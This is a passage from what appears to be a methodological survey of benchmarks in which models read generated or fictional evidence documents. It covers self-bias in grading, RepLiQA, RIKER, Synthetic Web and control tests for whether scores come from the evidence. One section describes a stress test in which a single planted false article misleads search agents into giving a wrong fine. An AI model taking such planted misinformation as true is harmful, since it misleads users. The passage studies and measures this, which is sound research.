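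The claim about equal effects is true of some errors. Suppose that a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong, that a reader answers a share *a* of the other questions correctly, and that it repeats the reference's mistake on a share *s* of the faulty ones. Its score is

(1 − e) · a + e · s

If the errors are random, such as a garbled number that no reader would repeat, *s* is zero for every reader. With 10% of references wrong, readers with true accuracies of 80% and 70% score 72% and 63%. Their order stays the same, and the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 9.

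A weaker reader can score higher than a better one if it shares the writer's mistakes. In another invented case, again with 10% of references wrong, reader A correctly answers 80% of the questions whose references are right, and reader B answers 82%. On the questions whose references are wrong, A repeats the reference's mistake 60% of the time and B 20%. A then scores 78.0% overall and B 75.8%.

Yuan and colleagues found that this happens in practice. When models supplied reference answers for human-written questions, their scores rose relative to other models' scores, and this rise was the largest part of self-bias. It would have been close to zero if reference errors had affected all models equally. ERI's builders could test their claim as Wu and colleagues did, by having another company's model write some of the reference answers and checking whether GPT-5 still comes first.

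### What could reconcile the results

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that people controlled the correct answers in some studies but not in others. Political scientists checked all 850 of o3's claims for Sci2Pol and corrected three. Selvam and Ghosh knew which errors the models had planted. These checks removed most of what Yuan and colleagues found to be the main cause of self-bias. In Yuan and colleagues' study, wording gave an advantage equivalent to about one percentage point or less, and the Sci2Pol swap was too small to detect an effect of that size.

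The type of grading also affects how much room a model has to favor its own style. Xu and colleagues' graders scored translations from 1 to 6 for qualities that included natural flow, which leaves much more room for this bias than checking for errors such as an answer that gives 35% where the source gives 48%.

The studies also differ in how closely the models were related. Xu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues tested each model on material it had generated itself, while Sci2Pol tested GPT-4o on material by o3, a model from the same company that may not share all of its tendencies. The studies differ in language too. Xu and colleagues found much less self-bias when their models wrote in English, the language of the other tests that found little or none.

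These explanations fit the results, but their relative importance is uncertain because no study has varied all of these conditions on the same models.

### From these tests to evidence documents

None of these studies had a model write evidence documents from scratch for existing human-written questions. The closest is the study with planted errors, in which models rewrote real passages, but it measured the effect of the grader, not the writer.

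Benchmarks such as TruthfulQA already have reference answers written by people. If the grader uses them, the largest cause of self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' study doesn't apply. The effect of wording alone should be small. Consistent with this, Ross and colleagues found that readers did no better with paraphrases from their own model family. There is still some reason for caution, because three of the four readers in *Blinded by Generated Contexts* followed their own passages more than those of other writers when a retrieved passage contradicted the generated one.

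There is also a risk, which these studies couldn't measure, that a model writing an evidence document will put the answer in it. A model that writes only the question still has to find the answer when it takes the test. Testing several models as both writers and readers would show whether they score higher on their own documents, but not whether they could have answered without the documents.

The risks are greatest when one model writes the documents, answers the questions and grades the answers without a human-written reference answer, because an error such as the one about Ransohoff can then pass through every stage. A reference answer would catch that error, but it wouldn't show whether a reader model that answered "Preminger" had used the document.

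## Using documents about invented facts

A benchmark builder can keep a reader model from answering from memory by giving it documents about invented people, places and events. No training text contains the rent on a newly invented flat, so a correct answer has to come from the document or from a good guess. Unlike counterfactual evidence, a fictional document usually doesn't contradict what the model learned in training.

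This method requires new questions as well as new documents, so it can't supply the missing documents for an existing benchmark such as TruthfulQA. It suits benchmark builders who are free to write both.

### RepLiQA

For *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) hired a data company to produce 17,954 documents about imaginary subjects, with five questions each (89,770 in total). The documents average about 970 words and cover 17 topics, such as local news, company policies and cybersecurity. One document describes a ransomware attack on the fictional Greenfield University on 15 October 2023, and one of its questions is which incident on that date showed the role of insiders in security breaches at educational institutions.

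The company assigned 80 to 90 people to write the documents and 40 to 50 to write questions and answers and check the results. All lived in India and had a bachelor's degree or were studying for one. For each document, the company paid the writer 400 rupees (about five US dollars), the person who wrote the questions 75, the person who answered them 75, and the checker 70. Producing a document with its questions and answers took an hour to an hour and a half, not counting research.

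Monteiro and colleagues showed the question writers only an automatic summary of each document, so that some questions would have no answer in the full text. About a fifth of the questions were unanswerable, and the reader should decline to answer them.

The team divided the material into five parts to keep it out of training data for as long as possible. They released the first in June 2024 and scheduled the others for December 2024 and for February, April and June 2025. They also proposed checking for leaks by subtracting a model's score on the latest part from its score on the first. A model that had trained on the first part but not the latest would have a positive gap. If the schedule held, all five parts have been public since June 2025, and a newer model may have trained on all of them. Its gap could then be close to zero even if it had memorised everything.

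The table shows recall, the percentage of the words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer.

| Reader model | TriviaQA, no document | TriviaQA, with document | RepLiQA, no document | RepLiQA, with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.96 | 86.80 | 8.59 | 60.85 |
| Mistral Large | 88.09 | 86.79 | 26.54 | 72.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.40 | 86.96 | 16.80 | 56.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.85 | 80.98 | 34.67 | 58.98 |

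On TriviaQA, GPT-4o's recall fell by 6 points when it received the documents, so its high score with them is almost no evidence that it can read documents. On RepLiQA, the documents raised its recall by 52 points. That figure is approximate because the scores without documents cover only the answerable questions, while the scores with documents may also cover the unanswerable ones.

### Good guesses

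GPT-3.5's recall of 34.67% without any document doesn't mean that a third of RepLiQA had leaked. None of the models tested without documents matched the reference answer exactly on even 1% of the questions. Monteiro and colleagues give three examples of GPT-3.5 scoring well without the text:

- One question asks what act Simon, who won an award for the most pogo-stick jumps in a minute, presented at a warm-up event. The answer is pogo-stick jumping. GPT-3.5 invented a record-breaking jump over twenty people, but its answer contained the right words because the question did.
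- Another asks what a Dr. Moreno noted about lack of sleep and mental health. GPT-3.5 replied that poor sleep raises the risk of disorders such as depression and anxiety, which is the reference answer. Dr. Moreno is imaginary, but any real doctor might have made the same remark.
- A third asks what the banshee is an omen of in countryside folklore. The answer is death, as it is in real Irish folklore, so this fact was never fictional.

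Recall also favours long answers because it doesn't penalise unnecessary words. Only 8% of the words in GPT-3.5's answers appeared in the references, compared with 16% for GPT-4o. The same problem affects the scores with documents, where Mistral Large had the highest recall but GPT-4o led on F1, which does penalise unnecessary words, with 61.9 to Mistral Large's 46.3.

When given the documents, every model in the table had lower recall on RepLiQA than on TriviaQA. Monteiro and colleagues take this as a hint that models rely more on memory than on reading. Memory probably contributes, but the scoring may too. RepLiQA's reference answers often include extra detail, while the prompt asked for the shortest possible answer, so a correct reply could omit many of the reference's words.

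*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025), a later study of whether models cite the passages that support their answers, avoided most of this difficulty by using only RepLiQA questions whose answers appear word for word in the document. Each model had to find the relevant paragraph among 20. GPT-5.2 answered 82.8% of the questions correctly, and Mistral Small 3.2, a much less capable model, answered 85.2%. Using invented facts had removed the advantage of knowing more, but the questions were still too easy to distinguish models that read well from average ones.

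### Who wrote RepLiQA's documents

Monteiro and colleagues say the documents were written by people who were told not to use language models, but their appendix gives reasons to doubt that all the writers complied. The team searched the documents for text in brackets and found 130 with unfilled placeholders, such as "[Your Company]" and "[Random Date After September 1, 2023]". Another 25 end with a note such as "[Conclusion omitted as per user request]", although the instructions that the company reported giving its writers contain no such request.

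The team also found two documents with a note that the conclusion had been removed, followed by a conclusion. Another document ends with the same five characters repeated 374 times and breaks off during the next repetition. A language model that gets stuck in a loop and reaches its length limit would produce this, but a file conversion error might too.

The notes about the user are the strongest evidence. A chatbot treats the person giving it instructions as a user. An employee writing for a manager would have no reason to use that word, or to say in the finished article that a section was missing. The simplest explanation is that somebody asked a chatbot for an article without a conclusion and pasted in the reply without reading it. The placeholders are weaker evidence, because people also write from templates and the company acknowledged using random name generators.

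The company told the team that "No language model was used by the content writers". The written instructions it supplied for writers and annotators, which it confirmed were complete, do not ban language models, though the company may have banned them in the video calls it used for training. The original Word files, whose editing history might have helped show whether the writers used a language model, are no longer available.

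Monteiro and colleagues also ran all the documents through Fast-DetectGPT, a program that estimates from the predictability of the wording whether a language model wrote a text. For comparison, they ran it on a set of model-written answers and on web pages from 2019 or earlier. They call the results preliminary and insufficient to conclude whether language models were involved, but they still list the detector among their precautions, along with the low scores without documents. Those scores can't show whether a person or a language model wrote the documents, because either could invent a university that the reader model knows nothing about.

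None of this establishes how many documents a model wrote. The placeholders and the notes about the user appear in fewer than 1% of the documents, but a writer who read the text before submitting it would have deleted them. The 25 notes would imply about 2,500 generated documents if a chatbot left one in every 100 articles, and nearly the whole collection if it left one in every 700. The workload does not settle the question either. Each writer produced about 210 documents in roughly three months, or three to four per working day. A person could manage that, but payment by the document gave every writer a reason to hurry.

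Doubt about who wrote the documents matters little for testing whether a model can find a fact in a text it has never seen, because the facts are invented either way. It matters much more for comparing generated evidence with human-written evidence, because the comparison would understate the difference if a chatbot wrote some of the supposedly human documents. Later work by Buchmann and Gurevych repeats the original paper's description of RepLiQA as human-written. A builder can remove the marked documents, but the authorship of the rest remains as uncertain as before.

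### Documents that a program fills in

In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) avoids the question of authorship by having a program write the documents from templates. The method, called RIKER, starts with a database of invented people, properties, dates and amounts. The program turns the entries into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, varying the tone, the order of the sections and the standard phrases. The documents draw on the same invented people, so a sales agent who closes a lease may also appear in a staff evaluation.

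Because the program starts from the facts, it can calculate the answer to any question, including one that combines many documents, such as the total rent a landlord receives in a given month. It can also grade answers without using another model. No language model writes the documents, so the model being tested can't benefit from reading text by a related model.

Anyone can replace a leaked collection by running the program again with new random choices. Roig tested four models on four collections of this kind. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each varied by 1.5 percentage points and averaged 83.8%, while the weakest model varied by 6.1 points. The top two models traded first place between collections, but the order was otherwise the same. This shows that the scores don't depend on particular names and numbers, but they could still depend on the templates, which were the same each time. If the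 templates make some facts unusually easy to find, those facts will be just as easy to find in every new collection.

RIKER can also measure how often a model invents an answer. Some questions are about people who appear nowhere in the documents, or about details missing from a document, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause about pets. Because the people are fictional, a model can't supply the missing fact from memory, as it might for real people, so any specific answer is made up.

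Roig (2026) ran a larger follow-up, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, which tested 35 models on about 172 billion tokens of text. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and dated from late 2025 or earlier. The table shows how often, in percent, some of them invented an answer at three input lengths. Each figure is the model's lowest rate across the hardware and randomness settings tested, so it somewhat understates the model's typical rate.

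| Reader model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50 | 56.67 | not tested |

The median model invented answers to about a quarter of these questions even at the shortest length. A model's skill at finding facts poorly predicted how often it invented answers. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered 90–91% of questions about single documents correctly, but GLM 4.5 Air invented answers 3.37% of the time and Llama 49.50%. The two models would score about the same on a benchmark in which every document contains the answer.

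### Fictional news

NeoQA (Glockner et al., 2025) consists of synthetic news articles about fictional events that unfold over time. Some questions ask for the time between two events, and others require following a chain of two facts. Each question has six possible answers. Buchmann and Gurevych gave their models the two articles containing the necessary facts, along with 18 others about the same series of events.

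GPT-5.2 answered 96.1% of these questions correctly, GPT-5 Mini 88.1% and Llama 3.3 70B 52.8%. The smallest Llama model scored 19.1%, barely above the 17% expected from guessing. NeoQA separates models much better than the RepLiQA questions do, probably because a model has to combine facts from two articles instead of finding one phrase. But GPT-5.2 has little room left to improve, so the test will be of limited use for comparing newer models.

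Buchmann and Gurevych also made a fictional version of BoolQ, an existing benchmark of yes-or-no questions about real passages. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, replace the people, places and other named things in both passage and question with invented ones, while keeping the style, the logic and the correct answer. This preserves much of the original author's structure, and replacing all the names together should keep the text coherent. GPT-OSS-120B then scored 90.0% on the rewritten questions, the same as Qwen3-32B and slightly less than GPT-5.2, so there is no obvious sign that it benefited from doing the rewriting. However, yes-or-no questions are still easy to guess, even with invented names.

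### A fictional web

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested search agents on four invented worlds written by GPT-5. Together the worlds contain 15,476 articles on 77 websites, some of them deliberately unreliable. Their example question is about the maximum fine under a fictional 2026 law for using an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. At least four articles give the correct figure of $2.5 million.

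GPT-5 wrote the questions too, and some were answerable from general knowledge. Shah and Ozgur therefore had GPT-5 try each question four times without any documents and removed it if at least two answers were right. They kept 587 questions. The filter reduces guessing but can't eliminate it. If GPT-5 guesses a question correctly with probability *q*, the question stays in the test with probability

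(1 − q)⁴ + 4q(1 − q)³

A question that GPT-5 would guess correctly half the time has a 31% chance of passing the filter, and one it would guess correctly a quarter of the time has a 74% chance. The filter also doesn't test whether other models can guess the answers.

In half of the trials, the researchers added one false article and placed it at the top of the results of the agent's first search. For the question about the fine, this article cites a made-up study and gives the figure as $8.7 million. The true articles remained available, and the agents could search for up to 100 rounds.

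| Reader model | Correct, ordinary search | Correct, with one false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

People who used the same search tool on 50 questions from one of the worlds scored 98% and 93%, which shows that those questions were answerable. The comparison with the models is somewhat unfair, because the people knew that the world was fictional and the models were not told this, although their prompt included a warning that sources could be unreliable.

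Because the experiment uses invented facts, the true fine and the false one are equally new to the model, which is hard to ensure with real subjects. The model can't recall the right figure from memory and has to compare the sources, so the large drop shows a failure to weigh evidence. The drop probably overstates how often this would happen on the real web, where a model may have learned enough about the subject to reject a false figure.

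The ordinary scores are harder to interpret. GPT-5 wrote the worlds and also came first, but it was the newest model tested, so its lead may have nothing to do with self-bias. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly in either condition. Shah and Ozgur report that over 99% of responses followed the required format, but scores of 0.3% and 0% would still justify reading some of the transcripts to check for a fault in the set-up. Outsiders can't examine the whole collection, because the researchers withheld part of it to prevent others from using their method to generate misinformation. We know about the traces in RepLiQA only because its makers searched their documents and published what they found.

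### What invented facts leave unsolved

Using invented facts prevents the reader model from answering most questions from memory, but it doesn't make the documents realistic. The articles in the Synthetic Web average about 600 words in each of the four worlds, compared with about 5,200 for the real pages in BrowseComp-Plus. Shah and Ozgur acknowledge that the prose may be more uniform than that of the live web. Roig lists what RIKER's documents lack, including scanning errors, inconsistent formatting, specialist jargon and sources that contradict one another. A benchmark builder could add such features, but would need access to some real documents to know which ones are common.

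The facts are also unusually tidy. RIKER's leases come from a database in which every rent has a single value. A real lease may have an amendment that changes the rent, or a clause that two lawyers read differently. Roig claims only that a system that can't find known facts in these documents will fail on real ones. A law firm could therefore use RIKER to reject a model, but it would still need real contracts to approve one.

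Reducing guesswork can make this problem worse. The easiest way to prevent guessing is to ask for an arbitrary detail that general knowledge can't suggest, such as an amount or an invented name. Questions about causes and consequences are easier to guess, as the one about Dr. Moreno shows, but they are often the ones that require reasoning. A benchmark builder who removes every guessable question may be left with a test of looking things up. A better option is to keep some of these questions and report scores both with and without the documents.

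There is some evidence that model rankings carry over from fiction to real text. Buchmann and Gurevych tested the same 18 models on NeoQA and on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from their published accuracies, is 0.98 (Spearman's ρ), and the top seven models are in the same order. However, the models range from one with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5.2, and such a wide range makes similar rankings more likely. Some models may also have remembered relevant Wikipedia content. The scores did not carry over. GPT-5.2 got 96.1% on the fictional news and 68.6% on the Wikipedia questions, although these can involve up to four steps and may be harder.

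Fictional documents also don't test how readers respond when a document contradicts something they believe, as happens in ordinary use. A model could read invented leases perfectly and still ignore a genuine document that corrects an outdated fact. Replacing the names in existing questions, as Buchmann and Gurevych did, doesn't help with this. If somebody replaced the mirror in TruthfulQA's question with an invented object, the question would no longer test whether evidence can correct a false belief, because no superstition would be attached to the object.

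## Testing whether a score comes from the evidence

A high open-book score can come from the documents, from the reader's memory or from hints the builder left in the test. A builder or reviewer can separate these sources by giving the same reader the same questions several times and changing only the document.

In an invented example, a benchmark's builder has generated evidence for every question and found real documents for 200 of them. One reader answers those 200 questions under five conditions, with the same grader and settings.

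| Document supplied | Correct answers | Accuracy | Difference from no document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 62% | – |
| Generated document from another question | 120 | 60% | −2 points |
| Generated document | 188 | 94% | +32 points |
| Generated document without its answer sentence | 170 | 85% | +23 points |
| Real document | 156 | 78% | +16 points |

The apparent evidence gain is 32 points, but it falls to 16 with real text.

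### No document

The run without documents comes first because it sets the baseline for the others. In it, the reader model gets 62% of the answers right from memory or by guessing, so documents can add at most 38 points.

The closed-book baseline can be too low if the reader declines to answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents but only 18.6% with them. Treating its closed-book accuracy as zero would credit the documents with every correct answer, including those it could have given without them. The closed-book prompt should therefore include an instruction to give a best guess, as the one in *LiveBrowseComp* did.

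The reader also needs the same reasoning setting in both runs. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that models recalled more facts when they reasoned before answering, even on simple questions. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think" repeated many times, its closed-book accuracy was 26.2% on one set of questions, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. On another set it was 55.4%, compared with 45.7%.

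The baseline without documents has to be measured separately for each reader. In *Hi-Q* (2026), GPT-4o-mini answered 13.1% of a sample of MuSiQue questions without documents, and GPT-5 answered 25.0%. A person can't stand in for the reader either. In *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026), three models judged that about 83% of a sample of wine questions could be answered without the source, but human reviewers could answer only about 12%. Khudov concludes that the models overestimate what general knowledge can answer, but a model may know more about wine than the reviewers did. The only reliable check is therefore to run the reader itself without documents.

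The closed-book baseline needs more careful interpretation if the builder has already used closed-book tests to remove questions. *RECON* (2026) removed questions that at least two of three models could answer without the text, and warned that those models' closed-book scores on the remaining questions were too low because the filter had kept questions that most of them failed. This differs from the distortion described earlier, in which filtering keeps the questions a model already knows.

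### A document from another question

Next, the builder shuffles the documents so that each question comes with one written for a different question. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) used this kind of swap instead of deleting part of the input. The swap keeps the prompt's usual form and approximate length, so missing text can't explain a change in the score.

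The reader scores 60% with the wrong documents, about the same as with none, so merely having a document in the prompt doesn't explain the 94% score. A wrong-document score of 75% would have been a warning sign that the open-book instructions might be encouraging the reader to guess more often, or that documents on related subjects might contain the answers to one another's questions.

A low score is harder to interpret, because irrelevant text can stop a model from giving a correct answer it would give without that text. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models sometimes declined to answer when given irrelevant text. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) examined 240 cases in which a model answered correctly without retrieval but failed with a random or low-ranked passage. The passage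 caused the error in 73% of these cases.

If the wrong-document score in the example had been 40%, subtracting it from 94% would have given a gain of 54 points. This overstates the gain, because the reader scores 62% with no document at all. The builder should measure the gain from the no-document score and use the shuffled documents only to look for unexpected effects.

### The document without its answer sentence

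Deleting the sentence that states the answer lowers the score from 94% to 85%, so only 9 of the 32 points depended on that sentence. The reader may have inferred the answers behind the other 23 points from the rest of the document, but there are also less favorable explanations.

One reason a reader can still answer correctly after evidence is deleted is that the remaining text contains the answer. If the builder deleted the second sentence of the invented passage about Nauru, the document would name only one country, so a reader could answer correctly by repeating that name.

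The builder can test for this by removing every mention of the answer and then progressively more of the text. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) applied a similar test to model-written reasoning. Removing explicit statements of the answer made little or no difference to accuracy, but cutting progressively more from the end steadily lowered it. The test used reasoning rather than evidence documents, but the result suggests that removing one sentence may not be enough.

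Another explanation is that related facts help the reader retrieve knowledge already stored in its parameters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the same model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, as measured by whether any of several attempts was correct. Some of the 23 points in the example may therefore come from stored knowledge that the reader could not retrieve in the closed-book run.

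To separate inference from recall, a person has to check whether each shortened document still supports the answer. A reader who answers correctly when the document no longer supports the answer must have drawn on memory or guessed. If the support is still there, the reader may have inferred the answer from the text. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) shows why this check matters, using language puzzles that solvers work out from example sentences. In one puzzle, only one example contains the Pali word *hoti* ("is"), and deleting that example makes two questions unanswerable. Other puzzles contain redundant examples, and a solver who relies on the text can do just as well without them.

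### The document with its answer changed

The builder can also edit a document to support a different answer and count how often the reader gives the new one. Giving the new answer shows that the reader can take an answer from the text even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. If the reader keeps the original answer, it may have ignored the document, or it may have read it and correctly rejected it as unreliable.

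The instructions have a large effect on the result. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer. They tested 15 systems, counting only the questions each system had answered correctly without documents. They used two prompts, one with instructions to treat the documents as the primary source even if they seemed mistaken, and the other with instructions to prefer the system's own knowledge if the documents contradicted well-known facts. The table shows how often three of the systems adopted the wrong answer on TriviaQA, averaged over three positions of the answer in the text.

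| Reader model | Told to follow the documents | Told to prefer well-known facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 26% |
| Search-R1 | 50% | 41% |

GPT-5.6 rejected most of the false answers even when told to follow the documents. It may have read the false statements and recognised them as false, as most users would want. The rejections therefore don't show that it gets its correct answers from memory when the documents are accurate.

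A better test uses questions that the reader could not answer closed-book, of which the invented example has 76. The reader is less likely to reject a plausible false answer to these questions, so if it keeps missing the new answer, it probably isn't using the document well. The prompt should also say that the task is to report what the document states.

The edited documents need checking too. Human reviewers checked a sample of 1,000 passages from Zhou and colleagues and found that 88.1% met all four criteria, which included supporting the new answer and not revealing the old one. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes an edit in which a program replaced "National Broadcasting Company" with "Pakistan Navy" but left "(NBC)" after it. A reader that answers "NBC" may have taken the answer from the document instead of its memory.

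Automatic edits to the evidence sometimes fail. The program used in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) to swap a name in one passage did so only 52% of the time, because it often found no name it could change. Counting the unedited passages as edited would make the reader model look more resistant to false evidence than it is.

### Several writers and several readers

Suppose that model A, the reader in the example, also wrote the generated documents. To check for self-bias, the builder has model B write a second set for the same questions and gives both sets to both models.

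| | Documents by A | Documents by B |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 94% | 90% |
| Reader B | 91% | 89% |

Model A scores 4 points higher with its own documents than with B's, which looks like self-bias. But B also scores 2 points higher with A's documents, so they may simply be easier. The builder can allow for this by subtracting one difference from the other:

(94 − 90) − (91 − 89) = 2 points

If the effects of easier documents and more skilled readers simply add together, these 2 points are the combined advantage that A and B have on their own documents. On 200 questions, an advantage this small could easily be due to chance. Testing a third reader that wrote neither set would help show how much easier A's documents are.

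Khudov's wine benchmark shows why the full table is useful. Five models wrote most of its 3,266 questions. Anthropic's models scored 9 to 10 points higher on questions written by an Anthropic model than on other questions, while Google's scored 6 to 10 points lower on questions written by a Google model. The full table showed that the Google model's questions were harder for every reader, so Google's models had no special difficulty with them. The Anthropic model's questions were easier only for Anthropic's readers, which is a clearer sign of self-bias.

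These were questions, not evidence documents, and the models had written them about different facts. A comparison of evidence documents can be better controlled because every writer can work from the same questions and answers.

### Real documents for some of the questions

The comparison with real documents is the most informative because it measures how much the generated text inflates the score. In the example, the reader scores 94% with generated documents and 78% with real ones. The same reader answered the same questions both times, so the builder can compare the results question by question.

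| | Right with the real document | Wrong with the real document |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the generated document | 148 | 40 |
| Wrong with the generated document | 8 | 4 |

Only the 40 and the 8 affect the difference. If *b* is the number right only with the generated document, *c* the number right only with the real one, and *n* the number of questions, then

difference = (b − c) / n = (40 − 8) / 200 = 0.16

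standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(48 − 5.12) / 200 ≈ 0.033

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 to 22 points, so the generated documents clearly raised the score on questions of this kind. The size of the increase is uncertain.

Pairing barely changes this interval, but it can matter a lot when two conditions give similar results. Suppose the model answered 12 questions correctly only with no document and 8 only with the wrong document. The difference is 2 points, with a paired interval from about −2 to 6. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give about −8 to 12.

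Results on individual questions are less reliable than total scores. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) ran each of two models twice on 215 puzzles with identical prompts. Between 9 and 13 puzzles changed from right to wrong, and a similar number changed from wrong to right, so accuracy moved by at most 1.4 points. The 8 questions in the example that were answered correctly only with the real document could therefore reflect ordinary variation between runs.

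Lopsided counts can also expose a mistake in a control. An earlier version of the study in *In RAG We Trust?* included a condition that was supposed to have no altered passages. However, 14 questions were answered correctly only with clean text, and 1 only in that condition. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. A reviewer asked for an explanation, and the cause was a formula that always altered at least one passage. Some answers had quoted the altered text, including a claim that the Eiffel Tower was in "Madrid, Germany".

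### Difficult documents and insufficient ones

The 16-point gap may arise because real documents support the answer but are harder to use, or because they don't contain enough information to answer the question. Only the first case is a fair test of reading.

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definitive answer. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts by this definition, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. It labeled the text insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions they sampled, even though the passages come with the dataset. The builder therefore can't assume that real documents are sufficient just because a benchmark supplies them.

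A correct answer from the reader doesn't show that the text was sufficient either. The best models in that study were correct on 35–62% of questions with insufficient text. Some of those answers came from training alone, some were correct guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some combined the text with what the model had learned in training.

In the invented example, suppose two people read the real documents and find that 24 of the 200 are insufficient.

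| Real document | Questions | Right with the real document | Right with the generated document | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 176 | 144 (82%) | 165 (94%) | 21 questions |
| Insufficient | 24 | 12 (50%) | 23 (96%) | 11 questions |

About a third of the gap (11 of the 32 questions) comes from insufficient documents. Excluding the 24 questions with such documents reduces the gap from 16 points to 12. The smaller gap is the better estimate of how much easier the generated text is to use, and the builder should recalculate closed-book accuracy on the remaining 176 questions before reporting an evidence gain. The builder should also report results on all 200 questions to predict how a system will perform in practice, since real searches return insufficient documents too.

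The gap may also be different for the questions without real documents, since they may be more obscure.

### Memory in tests with real documents

A reader can also answer from memory when the documents are real. *LiveBrowseComp*, from May 2026, provides evidence that this inflates scores on tests that use the real web.

The benchmark has 335 questions that depend on facts published in the previous 90 days. The questions come from records of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, excluding widely reported events. Reviewers searched for older pages that would answer each question and rejected the question if they found any. They also dropped any question that one of three people could solve within 30 minutes.

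Each model's score was its average accuracy over four attempts with web search. The table compares five of the 11 models on the new questions and on BrowseComp, whose questions are older.

| Reader model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 points |
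| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 points |

DeepSeek V3.2 ranked last of the 11 models on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, which makes it less likely that the new questions are simply harder.

Memory may not explain the whole drop. Recent and obscure pages may be harder to find with the one search service the models used, and people may search differently. But the models' behaviour also suggests that they relied on memory. On the version of BrowseComp with fixed documents, more than half of their searches began with information from their own reasoning rather than from a page they had found. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

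### Asking a model where the answer came from

Asking the reader model whether it used the document would be quicker. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how four models answer this question. After a model had answered a factual question, the researchers removed or replaced the document in its stored internal state. In the main experiment, this never changed the model's report of its source. The report did change when they copied in the stored state of the same question and answer from a run with a different document.

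The report therefore depends on information retained from answering, not on rereading the document. But the researchers did not establish that such reports are generally accurate, so a benchmark builder can't substitute them for the control tests.

A grader model can also judge the reader model's explanation. *CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025) did this with 33 questions about Written Exposure Therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. Each question came with the right guideline passages, the right passages mixed with distracting ones, or misleading passages. The grader scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well the supplied text supported its reasoning.

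Thirteen of the 18 models listed answered every multiple-choice question correctly, but their reasoning scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90. Potluri and colleagues conclude that accurate answers often came with reasoning that the text did not fully support. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because the multiple-choice test had only 18 questions and the reasoning scores seem to come mainly from the five open-ended ones. They also acknowledge that the grader may be biased.

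One result suggests that the reasoning score isn't enough on its own. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.88 for reasoning, higher than most of the models with perfect accuracy, but answered only 22% of the multiple-choice questions and none of the yes-or-no questions correctly. A formatting fault could explain this, and reading the raw answers would show whether it does.

Comparing accuracy across the three kinds of passage could have been a more direct test. If a model still answers every question correctly with misleading passages, its accuracy doesn't depend on having the right text. But the published accuracy figures don't separate the three kinds, and there is no closed-book score to compare them with.

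### What a paper should disclose

Readers can't run these controls without the documents, so a paper should report enough for them to judge the score. Khudov's paper is a useful example in some respects. It reports what share of the questions each model wrote, and it discloses that it kept 1,601 questions that its automatic check flagged as answerable without the source.

For a benchmark with generated evidence, a paper should state:

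- The name and version of the writer model, and whether it is related to any reader or grader.
- The full prompt, including any rules on length, style and citations.
- Whether the writer saw the reference answer, the wrong options or any source text.
- Every filter and retry rule, how many questions each filter removed, and closed-book accuracy before and after.
- The scores from the control tests for each reader, with the prompts, the number of questions and the intervals.
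- The claim that the score supports.

In the invented example, the reader answered 94% of the questions correctly when given generated passages, 78% when given real documents, and 62% when given none. The builder could report these scores but could not conclude from them that the reader reasons correctly from evidence 94% of the time.
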